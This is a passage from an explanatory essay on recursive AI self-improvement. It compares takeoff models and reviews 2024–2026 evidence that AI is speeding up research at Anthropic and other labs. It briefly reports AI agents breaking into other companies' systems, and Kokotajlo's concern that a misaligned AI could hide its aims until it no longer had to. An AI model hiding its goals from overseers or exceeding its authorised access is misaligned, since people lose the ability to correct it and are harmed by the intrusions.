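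The best answer to the comparison with science is Yudkowsky's point that past scientific progress never improved the brains of the people doing the research. The history of science is therefore good evidence that problems get harder, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if progress also produced more and better researchers.

Chollet's point about civilisation can also be answered, because the machine that improves itself need not be a lone brain. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches top human researchers, one leading AI company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, assuming such AI costs the same to run as today's. These systems would start with much of what people have written down. But a research community of copies would still face Chollet's problem of coordination. Trammell notes that copies of one model tend to share biases, and suggests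 that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects AI teams to become more varied eventually, though they are now less varied than human ones.

Part of Chollet's argument still holds despite these replies. If abilities depend on experience of the world, AI could speed up its own software research without gaining the experience it needs for other work. This resembles the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

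### Measurements that would narrow the range

AI companies already have some of the missing figures. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They found almost no data on spending to run AI researchers, which they need to estimate how fast research effort is growing and how much each gain in capability adds to it. They also want to know how much computing went into training each model since 2024, to separate better software from larger training runs. Estimates for models of several sizes would show how much of the progress depends on scale.

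Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report such figures in a standard form. Companies use their new systems internally first, so outsiders might not notice when automation begins to speed up research.

Other questions need experiments. To find out how much extra capability helps, a company could randomly assign its researchers older and newer models and compare their results. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. This would show how large a group can get before its agents start to duplicate work or get in one another's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

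The most useful experiment would test the computing bottleneck, since the two existing estimates of the elasticity lead to opposite conclusions. Companies could give research teams random amounts of staff and computing, but this would be expensive. Using AI agents instead of staff would cost less. The cheapest option Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or twice both. If managers expected little from doubling researchers alone but a great deal from doubling both, that would suggest that more AI researchers would add little progress without more chips.

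## What each account predicts

All three accounts predict very fast technological change. They differ on what people should see beforehand, how suddenly the change should come and what could prevent it. In the table, an asterisk marks a prediction that people could check before the change happens.

| | Accelerating change | Intelligence feedback | Growth economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to get a date | Extend the curve to a chosen level* | Estimate when AI can do the work of improving AI | Extend the growth of output, or estimate when machines can replace researchers |
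| Does visible acceleration come first? | Yes, over decades* | Not necessarily, but probably if AI takes over research gradually* | Yes, as machines take over more of the work* |
| How abrupt is the change? | Smooth | Months to decades, depending on delays and on how much each improvement helps | Gradual until machines can do nearly every task |
| If chips stop improving | The date slips unless another technology takes over* | A delay before the threshold; after it, software may keep improving | Output buys fewer machine researchers, which weakens the loop |
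| How growth ends | At distant physical limits | Improvements become too hard to find, or intelligence reaches a ceiling | A link in the loop breaks, or resources run out |
| If people slow development | Everything comes later and more slowly | The threshold comes later, but what follows may be just as fast | Less investment delays the explosion; a firm cap on machine researchers could prevent it |

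Accelerating change is the easiest account to check, because anyone can compare the price of computing each year with the curve behind Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045. But the price could stay on that curve even if the intelligence account were right about what comes next, so this test can refute Kurzweil's forecast more easily than it can support his explanation.

A better test is whether progress speeds up as AI takes over research. If it stays on the old curve throughout, that favours Kurzweil's account. If it speeds up while spending and the supply of chips grow as before, that favours the other two. To tell those two apart, a company could give one project more copies of an old model and another project a better model, with the number of copies unchanged. The growth economics account requires only that the first project speed up.

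### Slow and fast takeoff

A *slow takeoff* is a gradual passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and a *fast takeoff* is a sudden one. Feedback doesn't necessarily produce a fast takeoff, because an explosion can start gradually. A sudden jump can also happen without feedback.

Paul Christiano expects the gradual start. He considers an intelligence explosion "very likely", according to the AI safety website AISafety.info. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build AI just short of the decisive level before anyone reaches it. That weaker AI would already transform the economy, so the final step would start from a world already changing fast.

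According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano made this view testable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Suppose output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, and so on. This curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity eight years after the first doubling starts. The prediction still holds, because the four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins. On a smooth curve of this kind, the prediction fails only if each doubling takes less than a quarter as long as the last. That requires a growth exponent (p) above 3, and Roodman's fit to economic history gives about 1.55.

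"Slow" is therefore a misleading name. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson's median estimate was about three years from AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. He gave a 10% chance of less than three months and a 20% chance of more than ten years. When he instead measured from AI that could do 20% of AI research, the chance of a takeoff within three years fell from 50% to 30%, because he expected AI to automate its own field first, which makes the starting point earlier. Some disagreements about speed are therefore partly about when the takeoff begins.

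Yudkowsky expects a more sudden change, and he no longer thinks it requires AI to improve itself first. According to AISafety.info, he now believes that ordinary work by human engineers might produce large leaps in ability before then. His argument about the leap from apes to humans supports this possibility, because that leap happened without any ape redesigning its own brain. A single insight might produce a similar leap in AI.

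The disagreement depends on whether a slightly worse mind has only slightly worse effects. Christiano's argument requires this, and chimpanzees seem to be a counterexample, since they have nothing close to human civilisation. But apes were never selected for their ability to build a civilisation, whereas AI companies try to make each model more useful than the last, so they have a reason to find and fix whatever limits it. This makes a long period of nearly adequate but useless AI less likely, though AI could still lack an ability that nobody knows how to supply.

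Christiano's view is also easier to test. A four-year doubling of the economy would be visible well before the faster one. The jump Yudkowsky describes might give no economic warning.

### Three loops with different delays

Forethought divides the feedback loop into software, chip technology and chip production, which explains why the speed of a takeoff could vary so much. In the software loop, AI improves the methods for training and running AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories.

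A different step limits the speed of each loop. Training a new leading model takes about three months, although improving a finished model can take much less time. New chip designs can go into production within weeks, but making as many chips as already exist would take about a year at recent rates. Building a new chip factory takes years.

Forethought expects the earlier loops to keep running after the later ones begin, so it distinguishes three kinds of explosion. The table gives its rough estimates for *effective computing*, which counts better software as extra computing power.

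| Kind of explosion | Loops it needs | Longest delay | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Possible growth in effective computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Months | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months | 75% | 10¹⁸-fold |
| Full-stack | All three | Years | 90% | 10²³-fold |

These chances don't account for regulation, war or other human obstacles. They rise down the table because each row adds a loop to the ones above, and an extra loop can only speed progress up. But if progress accelerates only with all three loops, software alone was too weak, and the change would start more slowly.

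Forethought describes three plausible courses. In the gradual one, only the full set of loops is strong enough to accelerate progress, which starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as robots build more factories. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips before the software gains run out. In the bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and the chip loops start a second acceleration later. Observers could easily mistake the lull for the end of the explosion.

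Forethought now thinks a takeoff within minutes, hours or days, which Nick Bostrom considered possible in 2014, is very unlikely because the supply of chips is limited and training takes months. But it finds it conceivable that effective computing could eventually double every day or so, about a hundred times as fast as in recent years. As evidence that factories could in principle keep up, it notes that a population of fruit flies, and therefore of fruit-fly brains, can double in days. Forethought acknowledges that a fly's brain can't run whatever software someone gives it, which makes this weak evidence about chips.

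### If chips stall, and where growth ends

On Kurzweil's account, a stall in computing halts progress toward the singularity until a new technology takes over. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a modern version of this prediction. In its model, if computing grows half as fast, the length of task that AI can complete also grows half as fast. The paper reports that in two families of AI models, the relationship between the computing used in training and task length was roughly linear when both were on logarithmic scales. This supports the idea that scale matters, but it can't show how much a smaller supply of chips would slow the discovery of better algorithms.

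On the intelligence account, the effect of a stall in chip supply depends heavily on when it happens. Before AI can take over research, having fewer chips delays the point at which it can. After that point, AI could keep improving its own software without waiting for factories, as Forethought notes. This works only if researchers can make up for the missing chips, and the two existing estimates conflict on whether they can.

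In growth economics, the prediction depends on whether chips stop improving or factories stop making more of them. If chips only stop improving, companies can still spend their profits on more machine researchers, though at a higher price than they had expected. If factories can't make any more chips, extra output no longer leads to more researchers, just as it stopped leading to more people after the demographic transition.

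Physical limits probably wouldn't end growth early. Forethought assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will need about 10²⁹ calculations to train, while a person learns with about 10²⁴. Matching human efficiency would therefore be a 100,000-fold gain. Forethought guesses that a further ten-millionfold gain is possible beyond that, for the total of 10¹² in the table. The ten-millionfold figure is very uncertain, and ideas could become too hard to find long before AI reaches physical limits.

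### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, combines a trend with a feedback loop. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland describes the central event as an intelligence explosion that takes AI from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.

The group published a fuller model in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It has three stages:

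1. AI progress leads to an *Automated Coder*, which could replace a company's entire coding staff.
2. AI acquires *research taste*, the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments, until it matches the best human researcher.
3. AI does all the research and improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, or until progress fizzles and has to wait for more computing.

The first stage resembles Kurzweil's method because it extends a trend to a chosen level. The group thinks that early forecasts based on the brain's computing power, including Kurzweil's, have held up surprisingly well. But it preferred to extend a trend in what AI can do, and chose METR's time horizon. In the model, AI can also speed up research before it reaches the chosen level, so even this stage includes some feedback.

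This choice made the predicted date sensitive to a single parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing this parameter could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. The note expresses doubt that anyone can estimate the parameter precisely from a measure as loosely defined as the time horizon.

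In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to place the threshold, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, estimates that AI makes coders twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. Raising the threshold to a 32-fold speedup would add less than four months, while a doubling time of ten months would make the wait twice as long.

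All three methods give similar dates. The group finds this somewhat encouraging, but the methods share most of the model, and the same forecasters chose the parameters for each. The forecasters admit they could have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April 2026, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

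The forecast for what happens next is even less certain. With Lifland's median settings in the 2025 version, better research taste alone did not cause an explosion, because each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, however, the doublings got shorter. When the model also included growth in computing supply, it gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder and 43% within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip research and production.

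Takeoff is somewhat slower in the 2026 version. It simulates the training of the leading model, so a new idea brings its full benefit only after it has been used in training. Ord calls this delay the generation time.

Forecasters can check the first part of this prediction by measuring how much AI helps coders. They have much less evidence about the second part. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected little new evidence about takeoff speed in the following year and thought disputes over how to model it mattered more. He said one possible warning sign would be time horizons starting to grow faster a year or two before they head towards infinity. Growth had already sped up, but he leaned towards attributing this to companies rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, which they couldn't keep doing at that rate.

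### What slowing down would do

If the pace of progress drives the singularity, slowing progress delays it and makes it less abrupt. A ten-year pause delays every later stage by ten years. Halving the pace doubles the time left and gives people twice as long to adapt to each stage.

The intelligence account instead predicts that slower progress before the threshold would delay the explosion without slowing it. In the earlier example of an explosion with no acceleration before it, halving the pace beforehand delays the threshold by 50 years, but the explosion still takes 100 years because the rule that governs it hasn't changed. To slow the explosion itself, people would also have to keep progress slow after the threshold. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* therefore argues that time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it.

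In growth economics, slower investment also delays the explosion, though in Solomonoff's model the delay is small compared with the cut in spending. A firm limit on the number of machine researchers would have a larger effect, because extra output could no longer fund more research.

Pausing software progress could make a later intelligence explosion faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers a deal that halts software progress in about 2030 while countries keep adding computing power. The stock of computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an explosion five times as fast, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

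Those last figures are hard to believe. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that computing is not the only input, and that if an experiment takes a week, researchers still have to wait a week. But the basic concern doesn't depend on the exact speed. Forethought leans towards starting instead by halting the growth of computing and letting software improve slowly. It admits that this might be less safe in another respect, since large models that reason in readable text may be easier to supervise than smaller models that do not.

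In the AI Futures model's simulations, an early Automated Coder tends to go with a fast takeoff. This is compatible with the claim that delay would lead to a faster takeoff. If AI automates coding early, that suggests AI research is easy to automate, so the rest should go quickly too. But deliberately delaying the Automated Coder wouldn't necessarily make research harder to automate, and chips would keep accumulating in the meantime.

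Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 statement in which they ask the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. In the text, which the blogger Zvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they warn that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They want "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

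OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a similar reason after his company's AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying that AI development may need pacing to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". He is concerned with what AI can do at each level, and wants defences to be ready by the time AI reaches it.

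The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*. It recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The extra time would be used mainly for *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems share human aims. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that a few months would probably not be enough, because an AI system with different aims might hide them until it no longer had to. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the leading company slows down, but it gains only a few months and has to hope that its safety work has succeeded.

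Under the plan, if the deal broke down, the countries would also destroy the data centres built since it began, so that a renewed race would start from roughly the old position. Forethought doubts that they would do this, since each would lose enormously valuable property and might fall further behind.

Under this plan, the economy would still double about once a year by the mid-2030s, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work. Anyone who defines the singularity by the pace of change could reasonably say it had already happened. But the deal would hold AI at about the level of the best human experts for several years, so the step that Good and Vinge considered decisive would not yet have happened.

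## What measurements up to late 2026 show

AI systems could do far more in late 2026 than two years earlier, but that improvement would happen under all three accounts, so it doesn't favour any of them. A rise in the rate of progress is more informative, but it could have several causes, since companies were also spending more, buying more chips and training their models in new ways. The feedback loop is closing only if the rate rises because AI does more of the research, and that contribution is much harder to measure than the rate itself.

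### The level and the rate

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues used to measure capability, combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI. Epoch AI builds it with a statistical model like those used to compare school exams. A system counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable systems do badly on it. Epoch AI can therefore compare systems that were never tested on the same benchmark.

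In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch chose a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Choosing other numbers would stretch or shift all scores alike, so it couldn't turn steady progress into accelerating progress, but a nonlinear change of scale could. In statistical models of this kind, each extra point multiplies a system's odds of getting a given question right by about the same factor. A straight line on the index therefore means exponential growth in those odds, as with Elo ratings in chess. The index can support a claim that progress on this scale became faster, but it can't show how many times more intelligent one system is than another.

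According to Epoch AI, the best score on this scale rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The rate has not clearly increased since then. With data to the start of September 2026, Epoch AI puts the rate since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

Epoch AI also fitted several kinds of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the measures had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards, and for those three, a pair of separate straight lines predicted best. The speed-up seems to have come from reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before they answer.

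A new training method that raised the pace once should produce two straight lines, while a loop in which every gain speeds up the next should steepen the line continuously. But the early part of a hyperbola is hard to tell from slower kinds of growth, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its work on detecting accelerations tests for a single break, though real accelerations may be more continuous.

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI systems on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating a system's chance of success to the time a person needs. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR also takes a stricter 80% horizon from the same curve, which is always much shorter. Two hours is twice one hour, so doubling times make sense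 on this scale, although a two-day task need not be twice as difficult as a one-day task.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that AI time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These figures would be the same if the exponential growth rate were constant, so growth has sped up. The estimated size of the speed-up depends on the method. Epoch AI looked for a single change in the growth rate of the same measure and found a speed-up of only 40%, in October 2024.

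The newest horizons can't show whether growth has sped up again. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut recent values by up to 20%, but that is only about a month of progress at an 89-day doubling time. A shortage of long tasks matters more. The enlarged test has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it could report only a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

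### What the laboratories report about themselves

Neither measure shows how much of the research AI did. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that outsiders need direct evidence from AI companies.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a first attempt to measure how much of its research and development AI does. The Anthropic R&D Automation Index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above,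 and none had reached level 5.

This is direct evidence that machines are taking over design work, but it comes from Anthropic's account of itself, based on internal records such as Slack messages. The company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The index also measures work rather than progress. If the percentages measure time, and Claude did its 26% instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have the other 74% to do. Any larger gain would have to come from work that people and Claude do together.

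OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. The claim is about how much work OpenAI can delegate, and it doesn't establish how much faster its models are improving.

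Anthropic had meanwhile set itself a threshold of AI research assistance doubling the pace of progress. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two.

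On 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day it changed its position, saying in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing. Anthropic based the new judgement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The two judgements are compatible, but the later one relies partly on a forecast, so it is not a measurement of a sustained twofold speed-up.

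### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The closest thing to an outside test is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, training, computing and staffing. Most of the staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They had expected diminishing returns to make a large speed-up unlikely.

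The table compares METR's estimates with two others. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the range across METR's alternative analyses. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports Toby Ord's objection that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
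|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Scores of Anthropic's models before and after October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses of the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Ord's reading, with a one-off jump for Mythos | 1.4 times |
| METR's calculation from an indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 times |

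The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and include three models that the company had not released. Zvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in how fast scores rise.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up after an unusually slow start, or it may have tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals did. If it was catching up, part of its speed-up was not new progress for the field.

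METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR doubts that they could have sustained it for a year. Employees told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant. One described researchers giving Claude ten ideas at once to find promising directions.

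Outsiders can't yet check METR's 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research, but added, "it's hard to say exactly how much". METR's staff disagreed among themselves, and much of what they saw had several plausible interpretations. Their figure is an informed guess by people who saw private data, and it deserves more weight than a company's figures about itself.

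### What else changed at the same time

New training methods could explain the same pattern. In a November comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger points out that OpenAI's models roughly doubled their pace once, in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did so once, in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's change to AI coding agents, which were not good enough then. Anthropic's change might therefore be the same gain from reasoning training, arriving later.

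Anthropic's speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. That timing fits METR's explanation but doesn't confirm it, because better reasoning training could have produced both the higher scores and the better coding. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

The two explanations predict different things. A new training method should raise the pace of progress once, as it seems to have done at OpenAI. If AI is responsible, the pace should rise again as AI takes over more of the research. A second acceleration at the same company would therefore be much better evidence than the first that AI is speeding up its own development. Better data on training would help too. Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports that OpenAI has published how its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how badly they predict text after their initial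 training, improved over time. If Anthropic did the same, outsiders could see whether its gains came only from later stages, such as reasoning training.

Computing is harder to rule out as a cause of the speed-up than METR's finding suggests, because companies use chips to test ideas as well as to train finished models. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is computing for research. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips, so L and C rise together. If both double, progress doubles too, but the extra labour alone would have multiplied it by only 1.46. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for the extra chips reduces AI's share of the speed-up to below half. He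 accepts that Anthropic sped up. He had earlier checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but the check convinced him.

The extra chips belong in the feedback loop if Anthropic bought them because AI had made its researchers more productive. AI would then be an indirect cause of the gain, through the company's budget. If Anthropic would have bought them anyway, they are an ordinary input that was growing at the same time.

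Those budgets have grown very quickly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 when he wrote. Total growth can rise like this without any company growing faster than before. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

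### More code and more progress

Anthropic's output of code rose about eightfold. In a METR note (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated how much more productive this made its researchers. If they previously spent half their time coding, then by a standard economic formula, each would be √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. In his other models, productivity also more than doubled. But the calculation assumes that each new line is worth as much as a line written before 2025. By the same formula, researchers would be 2 times as productive if half the new code were worthless, and about 1.4 times if three-quarters were.

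One commenter on the note described a similar case, in which their team could test more product ideas in code but found good ones about as often as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the amount of code at Anthropic grew so much that human review became the constraint.

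METR's survey of AI use at work (2026) found a similar gap between output and results. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but respondents estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They put this gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. These figures are self-reported, and METR has tentative reasons to think they are too high.

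Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they are becoming difficult to run. METR (2026) found that AI tools slowed developers down in early 2025. It began a larger trial that August, and its newer data suggested that later tools sped developers up. However, many more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR thinks their absence probably makes the measured speed-up too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered.

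Self-reports from inside Anthropic are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) had found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its size and framing. Even if the figure of 12 is right, it describes people's work on their own tasks, while METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving only about twice as fast. A limited supply of chips, the growing difficulty of research, or work on tasks that matter little to the final model could explain the difference.

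### Naam and Amodei

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argued in September 2026 that AI was already helping to improve itself, but that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that it would need to be a little less than twice as strong. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons, which are that AI can automate only short parts of the research process, that each further gain yields less and takes more resources, and that AI was plainly improving but there was no sign yet that its rate of improvement was rising.

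The public record supports Naam on the rate, because the best scores have risen at a roughly constant pace since the step in 2024. It doesn't cover unreleased models, which METR examined in the following weeks.

Naam has since used figures from OpenAI and Google on how people there use AI in their work, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could do at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's horizons had predicted. He argues that real work is messier than benchmarks, which favour tasks that a computer can mark.

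Naam and METR may both be right. METR found a speed-up on well-specified tasks at Anthropic, whereas Naam relies mainly on data about less tidy work at OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has published less data of this kind. But benchmarks can understate progress. METR notes that the rise in mathematics scores hasn't sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics and could improve just as suddenly. The comparison is weaker for experiments that take months, because checking a proof doesn't require training a new model.

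Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that in a second part on 30 November, he wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to "in the near future". Amodei and Naam therefore agree that AI helps with the research and that people still have to do part of it. They disagree about how strong the self-improvement loop is and how soon it could run without people. Amodei has seen evidence on these questions that Naam has not, but his company decides how much of it to publish.

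### What each account can claim

The accelerating-change account fits the steady rise in the best scores from 2024 to 2026, which continued as companies handed more of their research to AI. Kurzweil could also describe reasoning models as a new method taking over from an older one. But progress sped up abruptly in 2024, rather than along a smooth curve. A forecast that extended the earlier trend of 8 points a year would have been about 15 points too low by September 2026, which is about a year's progress at the new pace.

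AI companies' spending supports the growth-economics account. They have spent revenue on chips and used the chips to run AI agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. The record doesn't separate the gain from having more agents from the gain from having better ones, because Anthropic increased their number and quality together.

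AI now does a growing share of AI research, and an outside group with unusual access considers this the main cause of a speed-up at one company. This evidence supports the intelligence account, but it doesn't yet show that the self-improvement loop sustains itself. If each improvement leads to only half as much further improvement (k = 0.5), the loop could double the pace of progress once and then hold it there. Reaching four times the old pace would require k to rise to 0.75.

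From late 2026, deliberate delays will make a slowdown harder to interpret. In his November essay, Amodei said that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. If its progress slows in 2027, the delays could be the cause, even if the self-improvement loop is getting stronger.
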